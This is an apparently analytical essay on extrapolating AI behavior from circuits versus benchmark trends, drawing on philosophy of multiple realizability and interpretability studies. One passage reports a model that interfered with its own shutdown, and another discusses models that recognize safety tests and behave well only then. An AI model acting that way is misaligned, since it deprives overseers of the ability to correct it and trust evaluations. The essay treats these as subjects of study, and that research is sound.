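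Physics contains a clearer case of behavior that doesn't depend on details. The philosopher Robert Batterman (2000) used it in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* to explain how multiple realization is possible. Every ordinary fluid has a critical point, a temperature and pressure at which its liquid and vapor become indistinguishable. As fluids approach that point, the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks according to the same power law, even when their molecules are quite different. As some magnets heat up, their magnetization shrinks in the same way.

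Batterman argues that deriving this behavior separately for each fluid from the forces between its molecules would not explain why the fluids behave alike. Physicists explain this with renormalization, in which they repeatedly average over small-scale detail and work out which features of a system still affect its large-scale behavior. Most features don't, and the few that do, such as the number of spatial dimensions, are common to all the systems that behave alike.

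An explanation of this kind would answer Kim, because it gives a reason to project from one realizer to another, unexamined one and states the conditions under which we may do so. Likewise, someone predicting how a stronger AI system will behave would need to show that the differences between possible circuits don't affect that behavior. Even a smooth trend in test scores doesn't show this, because we would also see one if all the models measured so far happened to work in the same way.

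### Shapiro's dilemma

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro asked whether multiple realization is as common as people in this debate assume. His argument, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is a dilemma. If two things differ only in properties that don't matter for their function, they are not two realizations of it in any interesting sense. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one, for example, differ physically but not in how they pull corks. If two things do differ in the properties that matter, they work in different ways, and few laws will be true of both. Those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as that camera eyes and compound eyes are both for seeing.

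Mark Couch made a related argument about the eyes of octopuses and primates. The two kinds of eye have different visual pigments and retinas, and they focus light differently. As a result, they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds, so it is doubtful that they perform exactly the same function.

The first half of the dilemma is useful to people who project from mechanisms. Two networks trained from different random starting points will have different parameters in almost every position, and this alone might seem to make it hopeless to look for one mechanism in both. By Shapiro's test, most of those differences could be like the color of a corkscrew. (How much detail should count is a further dispute, in which William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accuse philosophers of describing brains finely and minds coarsely.)

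The second half is a weaker objection to behavioral forecasts than it first appears. Shapiro was asking whether a category is worth having in science, and dull generalizations may not justify one. But "any model that scores well on this test will copy a paragraph correctly" could be dull and still be what a forecaster wants to know. The difficulty for the forecaster is that there will be few such generalizations, and it is hard to say in advance where they stop holding.

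### Which kind of evidence does it favor?

People who cite multiple realizability as an objection to extrapolating from mechanisms often have something like Fodor's view in mind. On that view, if systems that work differently perform the same function, we should prefer generalizations about the function because they will outlast generalizations about any one mechanism.

On Kim's view, if the stronger system copies by a different mechanism, what we learned about the old system's copying behavior won't apply to it any more than what we learned about the old circuit, because the old circuit produced that behavior. Both kinds of evidence would support conclusions only about systems built alike. A person who accepts Kim's argument therefore can't use multiple realizability as a reason to set mechanisms aside and rely on test scores.

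Even Fodor's view offers limited support for relying on test scores. The generalizations he defended were supposed to be laws, which hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Scores from three Pythia models need not reflect any law. They may be like the millions of jadeite samples in Kim's example, which don't confirm a generalization about all jade.

Block notes that realizers are often multiply realized themselves, which is another reason why multiple realizability isn't simply an argument for behavior and against mechanisms. The copying circuit is an example. Researchers identify induction heads by what they attend to, so an induction head is partly a functional kind, and many arrangements of parameters could realize it. Someone who thinks Fodor was right about money has no principled reason to deny that there could be equally good generalizations about induction heads. The choice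 is then between generalizations at several levels of abstraction, and those about outward behavior are the most abstract.

### Multiple realizability in neural networks

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think neural networks are the most plausible examples so far of human psychological abilities realized in something other than a brain, though they say proving this for a particular network would take more work. They mainly examine an inference many people have drawn from multiple realizability, that if the mind could run on different hardware, then people who study the mind can ignore the hardware.

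McGrath and Russin reject this. They think multiple realizability, given some plausible further premises, does imply that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. But it does not follow that studying the brain is irrelevant to studying the mind. In their example, people can play chess with wooden pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand, so being a pawn is not a matter of having a particular shape. But suppose someone is trying to work out the rules by watching a game played with wooden pieces. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a strong clue that they all move in the same way. It is a good clue even though a game played with coconuts would not provide it.

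McGrath and Russin use the point against Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might at best be "mere implementations" of the symbolic processes that psychologists already study. They reply that psychologists' ideas about those processes are usually vague. If a language model turns out to implement something like the grammatical structures that linguists describe, researchers can examine it to see which operations it uses and whether it needed them built in or could learn them from data. The findings may lead researchers to revise the theory.

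In the chess example, the shape of the pieces helped the observer learn a rule, but only the rule carries over to the game with coconuts. Similarly, a researcher who takes apart a small model may get a more precise account of the function it computes than behavioral tests would have given, and may then reasonably expect a stronger model to compute that function too, if training favors it. This inference is compatible with multiple realizability, but it doesn't support predictions that depend on the particular mechanism, such as where copying will break down. McGrath and Russin were writing about how to form and test theories of cognition, where the goal is to know the shared rule, and they don't claim that the details of one realization will be found in the next.

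Some writers on AI safety are more pessimistic. They think multiple realizability limits the whole project of breaking AI systems into causal parts to explain and predict their behavior. If a network can produce the same behavior through many internal pathways, they argue, then identifying one pathway won't tell us enough, and they expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

Part of their evidence is an experiment on the language model Chinchilla 7B. Researchers disabled whole layers while the model was recalling facts, and other parts of the network compensated, typically restoring about 70 percent of the original output. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches off random components and could have encouraged the network to develop backups.

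This is multiple realization within a single system, like McClamrock's variable that moves around in memory. It complicates ablation, because a model may perform almost as well without a component even if that component was doing something. An account of copying that names one circuit may also be incomplete, because it leaves out what takes over when that circuit is disabled.

Compensation by backups is weaker evidence about stronger systems. A larger model might have the same main pathway and the same backups as a smaller one, in which case a fuller account of the smaller model would extrapolate to the larger one. Compensation is also a causal process, so researchers can intervene on it to learn how it works and check whether it works the same way in models of other sizes.

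## The case for projecting from behavior

A forecaster who doubts that the next model will contain the last one's circuits can try to project from behavior instead. Some behavioral regularities seem to hold across systems that work differently inside, much as Fodor thought Gresham's law holds across monetary exchanges that differ physically. If many systems have shown such a regularity, we have some reason to expect it in the next one, even if we haven't established that it works the same way.

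### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the main example. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its parameters, its training text or the computation they spend on it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that, if we leave out its term for the amount of text, looks like this:

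L(N) = E + A / N^α

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and E is a loss that no model gets below, however large. Researchers choose E, A and α to fit the losses of models they have already trained.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.1. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, so a model with 10 billion parameters should have a loss of 2.1 − 0.25 = 1.85. The remaining drops (0.25 + 0.125 + ...) add up to 0.5, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.6. The exponent α is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.34 from real models.

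This calculation uses no information about attention heads, and the regularity holds despite large changes in how a network is built. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The shallow network can't carry out a computation that takes 48 layers in sequence, so the two probably work differently inside. OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

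Still, physicists can explain why different fluids share a power law near their critical points, so they can tell when to expect it. Researchers have proposed explanations of AI scaling laws but haven't settled on one, so confidence in the next extrapolation rests mostly on the success of earlier ones.

A bigger difficulty is that few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. In late 2026 OpenAI published the loss of many of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining loss. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a perfect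 forecast of pretraining loss would have missed it.

### How forecasts of capability have fared

Forecasters therefore also extrapolate from measures of what models can do. The best known is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

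METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64. If horizons grew at the faster pace for two years, a forecast based on the seven-month trend would have correctly predicted exponential growth but been too low by a factor of almost six.

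The tasks also became too easy to measure the strongest models well. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update, published on November 20, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that this update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

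ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time of METR's horizons moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since one plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so steady exponential growth in task length, measured in human time, need not mean steady progress by any other measure.

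The second long series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Someone projecting the earlier rate from April 2024 to November 2026 would have expected a gain of about 21 points, while the later rate gives about 39.

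Forecasts made after the break have done better. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 in December 2024, and adding 14 points a year to that gives about 169 for mid-November 2026. On November 11, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the newest score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The projection was therefore too low by about four months' progress over almost two years. The error may be smaller than that, because *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch computes the scores.

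*METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The slowdown has not happened so far. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue that public models alone show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

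Extrapolating from benchmarks to ordinary work is riskier than extrapolating from one year's benchmarks to the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He attributes this to the benchmarks favoring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. If he is right, the trend may be sound for tasks like those in the benchmarks, and the mistake is projecting it onto other kinds of work.

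### Reversals and sudden jumps

On some tests, performance has got worse as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) presents eleven such tasks, collected through a public contest. One describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose someone accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10, and wins. The bet was bad, but larger models more often approved of it because it had paid off.

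Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on a set of models that included a larger one. Performance on six tasks fell with model size and then rose again, and only four still declined steadily. Anyone who had extended the original downward trends would have been wrong about most of the tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier, distracting task. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and only the largest can ignore it. Someone who suspected this could have predicted a recovery, but not the model size at which it would happen.

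Other abilities have appeared abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed tasks on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones far above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring produces many of these jumps. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p¹⁰ (treating the tokens as independent):

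| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Steady improvement in the left column looks like the sudden appearance of an ability in the right one. A forecaster who tracked the left column would have predicted it, which partly supports behavioral forecasting. But the forecaster would need to know beforehand which smoothly improving quantity underlies the ability, and test scores alone may not reveal that.

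### Why a trend can end without warning

Suppose a horizon would grow exponentially as x if nothing limited it, but has a ceiling K and follows the logistic curve H = x / (1 + x/K). The shortfall from the exponential, as a fraction of x, is exactly H/K. When the horizon has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, it is only 5 percent below the exponential, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Yet if the exponential forecast doubles every four months, it will pass the ceiling about 17 months later.

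METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowing, and because small differences in data from only the early part of such a curve imply very different ceilings. The estimated floor in the invented scaling law above is also sensitive to small differences. If the third model's loss had been 2.12 instead of 2.10, the forecast for the next model would be 0.04 higher, but the estimated floor would be 0.08 higher.

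Trends can also steepen. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. Earlier test scores could not have shown that developers were about to change their methods. People who knew the developers' plans might have anticipated the change, using causal knowledge about how models are made rather than which circuits they contain.

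### Would knowing the circuits have helped?

None of these failures shows that studying circuits would have led to better predictions, and some researchers doubt that it would have. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, the skeptics start with how little existing explanations cover. They estimate that replacing a model's induction heads with a few lines of code that do strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the performance lost by ablating those heads.

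Their main argument is that an explanation could recover most of a strong model's performance while describing only what a weak model can also do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crude predictor based on word frequencies has a loss of 7.0, a weak language model 2.1 and a strong one 2.0. The weak model achieves 4.9/5.0, or 98 percent, of the strong one's improvement over the crude predictor. An explanation that recovers 98 percent of the strong model's performance might therefore leave out everything that makes that model dangerous, so Greenblatt thinks explanations of large models need to recover about 99 percent. Nanda answers that the important differences probably lie in a few places where the stronger model gets something right, so an explanation of those places could be valuable even if it left out much else. That seems possible, but the participants knew of no explanation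 that had done it.

They also suggested testing whether researchers understand why a model refuses requests by having them write innocent-looking prompts that it will refuse. The skeptics wanted a comparison with simpler methods too, asking "could we have learned these facts by just playing with the model?"

The answer was yes in one later case, which Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described to Robert Wiblin in 2025. A model had interfered with attempts to shut it down. Nanda's colleague read its written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, it stopped resisting. This was a causal experiment, but the team changed only the prompt. Nanda still thinks that looking inside models is useful, though he has given up hope of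 understanding them completely.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that mechanistic interpretability is based on a misunderstanding of complex systems. It points out that meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and argues that a description of a huge model short enough for a person to grasp will omit the unusual cases where risks often arise. It cites work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. If an account of a circuit doesn't hold for a new format in the same model, it is hard to be confident that it will hold for a different model.

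But the essay's own examples don't favor relying on outputs alone. Weather forecasters have long used equations that describe causal relations among pressure, heat and moisture, at a coarser level than molecules. Representation engineering, the alternative that AI Frontiers recommends, also involves looking inside the model, to study and alter patterns of activity across many neurons. The objection about unusual cases applies to a capability index at least as much as to a circuit, because an average over many tests gives little information about rare failures.

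### Hypotheses that fit the same scores

The objection to forecasting from behavior is that test scores can't distinguish between two mechanisms that have produced the same outputs on every test so far. Both mechanisms make those results equally likely, so by Bayes' rule, more results of the same kind don't change the odds between them. This doesn't matter if conditions stay the same, because both mechanisms support the same forecast. But the forecasts differ for conditions in which the mechanisms produce different outputs, and a more capable model is likely to encounter such conditions because people will give it work that they didn't give its predecessors.

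A defender of behavioral evidence can answer that researchers should run more varied tests, as Nanda's team did. With an existing model, this is often the easiest way to find out. But more tests don't help when testers can't reproduce the condition that matters, as with a model that recognizes safety tests and behaves well only during them. If developers have trained a series of models to pass the same safety tests, we would expect scores to rise smoothly whether the models were becoming safer or better at recognizing tests. To tell which is happening, researchers need another kind of evidence, which could come from inside the models or from watching them when they have no reason to suspect a test.

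## Evidence that networks with the same behavior work differently

Test scores can't distinguish between mechanisms that have produced the same outputs so far, but this matters in practice only if systems with matching outputs often work differently. Biologists and AI researchers have investigated whether they do by collecting many systems that do the same thing, then examining their parts or testing them in unusual conditions.

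### A rhythm in the crab's stomach

The best-known biological example is a small group of nerve cells that drives part of a crab's stomach. Three types of cell, PD, LP and PY, fire one after another in a repeating cycle called the pyloric rhythm. The timing depends on the strength of the connections between the cells and on each cell's conductances, which measure how easily different ions pass through its membrane.

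Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with a different combination of connection strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a similar result in a small set of more abstract model circuits. These circuits all had to match the real rhythm's timing, and their cells started and stopped firing in the same order. Yet seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

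Whether these circuits have different mechanisms is debatable, since they contain the same types of cell and differ mostly in degree. But the differences can matter when conditions change. Marder's group studied this by removing the circuit from real crabs and warming it. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang and colleagues report that the cells' relative timing was similar across animals at moderate temperatures but varied more above about 23°C, and that the rhythm broke down with enough heat. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* describes experiments with extreme acidity and alkalinity. The stomach and heart rhythms both tolerated a wide range, but the limits differed between the two circuits and between animals.

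Nobody measured every conductance in these animals, so it is an inference that hidden differences caused the different breakdowns, although the simulations make it plausible. Simulations also raise a problem for experiments that remove parts. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* added temperature to the three-cell model and found that deleting one of a cell's currents could have different effects at low and high temperatures. A researcher who tested the deletion only at low temperatures could wrongly predict how the same circuit would behave at high ones.

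### Two ways to add on a clock

Trained networks give clearer evidence of different mechanisms because researchers can read every parameter. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, but at 59 instead of 12.

To work out that 10 + 3 = 1, both algorithms that Zhong and colleagues describe start by placing the numbers around a circle, 30° apart, with 0 at 0°. So 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

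The Clock algorithm adds the angles 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. If the circle has a radius of 1, then 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is at about (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15° from the center. Doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1 again. The doubling works because all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center. The midpoint for 6 + 7, for instance, is on the opposite side of the center, at 195°, and doubling gives 390°, the same angle as 30°.

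The weakness of the Pizza algorithm is that some midpoints are very close to the center, where their direction is hard to read:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Answer | Midpoint's distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 + 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the numbers are directly opposite each other, so both midpoints are at the center and the algorithm can't distinguish an answer of 10 from an answer of 0. With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. The networks reduce the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

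Zhong and colleagues also used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. For numbers a and b on a 12-hour clock, the Pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score proportional to |cos(15° × (a − b))|, which is the distance in the table. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer the same score whatever the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight every position equally. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. With only one circle left, that network got 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right, while the standard network got every sum right.

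Both intact networks correctly answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so no untested sum is left that could tell them apart. The difference shows up only in the scores behind the answers and in how the networks behave when someone removes part of them.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, and kept the networks that reached 100 percent accuracy. As attention got stronger, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. So making a network larger by widening it can change its algorithm without changing its accuracy.

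Many networks seem to have used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did about 10, 12 and 6 percent of those with two, three and four layers. Zhong and colleagues didn't work out what the others were doing. Even a perfect understanding of a one-layer network with circles would therefore have given little reason to expect the same algorithm in a four-layer one. This is one toy problem, and it may have more solutions than most, but induction heads, which perform a much more widespread function, can also be built in more than one way.

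### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, a language model from Google, on the real language task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They ran the training 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained copy and using the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT.

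All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new sentences like those in the training data. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on pairs of sentences that share words but in which the first doesn't imply the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the runs scored anywhere from 0 to 66.2 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so the lowest-scoring runs were consistently treating shared words as a sign that one sentence implied the other.

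The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the new test's six main categories. All of them failed on passive sentences, for example, scoring 4 percent or less when judging whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers".

McCoy and colleagues tested only behavior, so their results don't show that the runs had different mechanisms. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that compared the runs' parameters. The runs that did relatively well on word overlap and the runs that failed were in separate "basins". You can move gradually from one network's parameters to another's within a basin without passing through a network that does the task badly, but the intermediate networks between basins are worse.

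This finding links the split in behavior to a difference inside the networks, since the more successful runs seem to have used sentence structure while the others treated sentences more like unordered bags of words. But it doesn't identify the parts that handle word order in either group, so it is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the work on modular addition.

### Keeping track of a shuffle

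In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task in which they could both look inside the networks and test them beyond their training. The network reads a list of rearrangements of three or five objects and must predict the objects' order after each one, like someone following cups in a shuffling game. Many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation, including evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into the five-object version.

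Each network learned one of two methods. The first, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, combines neighboring pairs of rearrangements, then neighboring pairs of the results, and so on until one rearrangement remains. This takes three rounds for eight rearrangements and seven for a hundred.

In the other, the parity-associative algorithm, the network first computes parity, which is whether the objects are an even or an odd number of swaps away from their starting order. Three objects have six possible orders, three even and three odd, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. The network then uses a version of the associative method to choose among the rest.

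To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Probes could recover parity from early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only at the end of the associative networks or not at all. Li and colleagues also replaced parts of a network's activity on one list with its activity on another and checked which replacements changed the answer. Only the parity-associative networks had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd rearrangements. Li and colleagues say these signs are necessary but not sufficient for each method, so the real computations may be messier than the two descriptions.

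Sometimes two networks learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of their training examples. Networks with GPT-2's design split about evenly between the two methods. Those with Pythia's design usually learned the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative method if they hadn't. The number of parameters had little effect. Li and colleagues could also get networks to learn the parity-associative method by first training them to predict parity alone.

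Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the length of the training lists and then got abruptly worse, but their mistakes differed. On lists slightly too long for them, parity-associative networks began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. Associative networks began to get both wrong at the same length, and they generally stayed accurate on longer lists than parity-associative networks did. A researcher who knew which method a network used could have predicted the kind of mistake it would make, even without knowing the exact length at which mistakes would start.

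Li and colleagues trained five networks on lists of rearrangements that grew from 10 to 25, 50 and finally 100. After training on lists of 25, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that learned the associative method could also handle 50. The other three had learned the parity-associative method. However, Li and colleagues sorted networks in their later experiments by how well they generalized to other lengths, so those runs are not independent evidence that the method determines how far a network generalizes. The better evidence comes from the networks they had examined with probes and replacements.

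### One network, many explanations

These studies all compared several networks, but a different problem arises when several explanations fit a single network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this non-identifiability, by analogy with statistics, where data sometimes can't determine a model's parameters.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or". On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of more than 45,000.

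Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from possible algorithms and looking for them in the network. Two ways of computing the function are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same answer for every input but have different intermediate steps. To test whether the network followed either one, Méloux and colleagues changed the activity of the units that supposedly carried out a step and checked whether the output changed as the formula required. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to parts of the network. So this common kind of intervention didn't show which algorithm the network was using.

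This is easy to confuse with multiple realization. Méloux and colleagues had one network with one set of parameters, and its next output will be the same whichever explanation they prefer. Multiple realization requires different systems that do the same thing in different ways, like the Clock and Pizza networks, and such systems may give different outputs on the next input. (The 85 circuits are a partial exception, since they show that the network contains more than one set of parts that would be enough on its own.)

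Comparing published explanations of two networks can give the wrong answer about whether the networks share a mechanism. Two research teams could publish different explanations of networks that work in the same way, because many explanations fit and each team happened to find a different one. They could also fit the same formula to networks that work differently.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each one predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. That seems right for the network researchers have examined, but it is less reassuring when they extrapolate to a larger one. Only the first formula gives them a reason to expect the larger network to have a part that computes "A or B", yet the evidence from the small network supports both formulas equally.

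The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. The median fell as they trained one network to compute more logical functions at once, but it stopped falling at about four functions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

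*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* follows up on this work by examining when an explanation is unique. Like the earlier work, it used small networks trained on logical tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Task complexity strongly predicted whether a network had one causal pathway or several.

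No one knows whether any of this holds for large language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation might seem to get around these difficulties, but its results can be misleading. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carried out the experiment on Chinchilla 7B in which later layers compensated for disabled ones, a phenomenon that researchers call self-repair. (The lead author is Thomas McGrath, not the McGrath who wrote with Russin about multiple realizability.)

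Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts that it could complete only by recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect, which is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although it should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also deprive later layers of information they need.

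When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, other layers made up for 70 percent of its contribution. If that layer had been adding 1.0 to the score of "baseball", removing it would have lowered the score by only about 0.3. Two effects together account for this recovery. In one example, when they ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more. Also, some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less.

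In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and irregular. Its size could vary widely from one token to the next for the same head, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head.

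Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup mechanism. Language models repeatedly divide their internal activity by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the contributions of other components larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. They isolated the effect in the last layer of one Pythia model, where no later component could have compensated for the missing head. This weakens the inference from self-repair to multiple realizability, because a model can partly recover from an ablation without having a second way to do the task.

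Layers also partly cancel one another in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. So disabling a layer may leave the next layer with less to undo, and the model may lose less than the disabled layer seemed to be adding.

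Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the research on circuits has used GPT-2, so this result is a good reason not to assume that GPT-2's layers interact in the same way as those of newer models. The pattern also depends on training, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5 percent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 percent.

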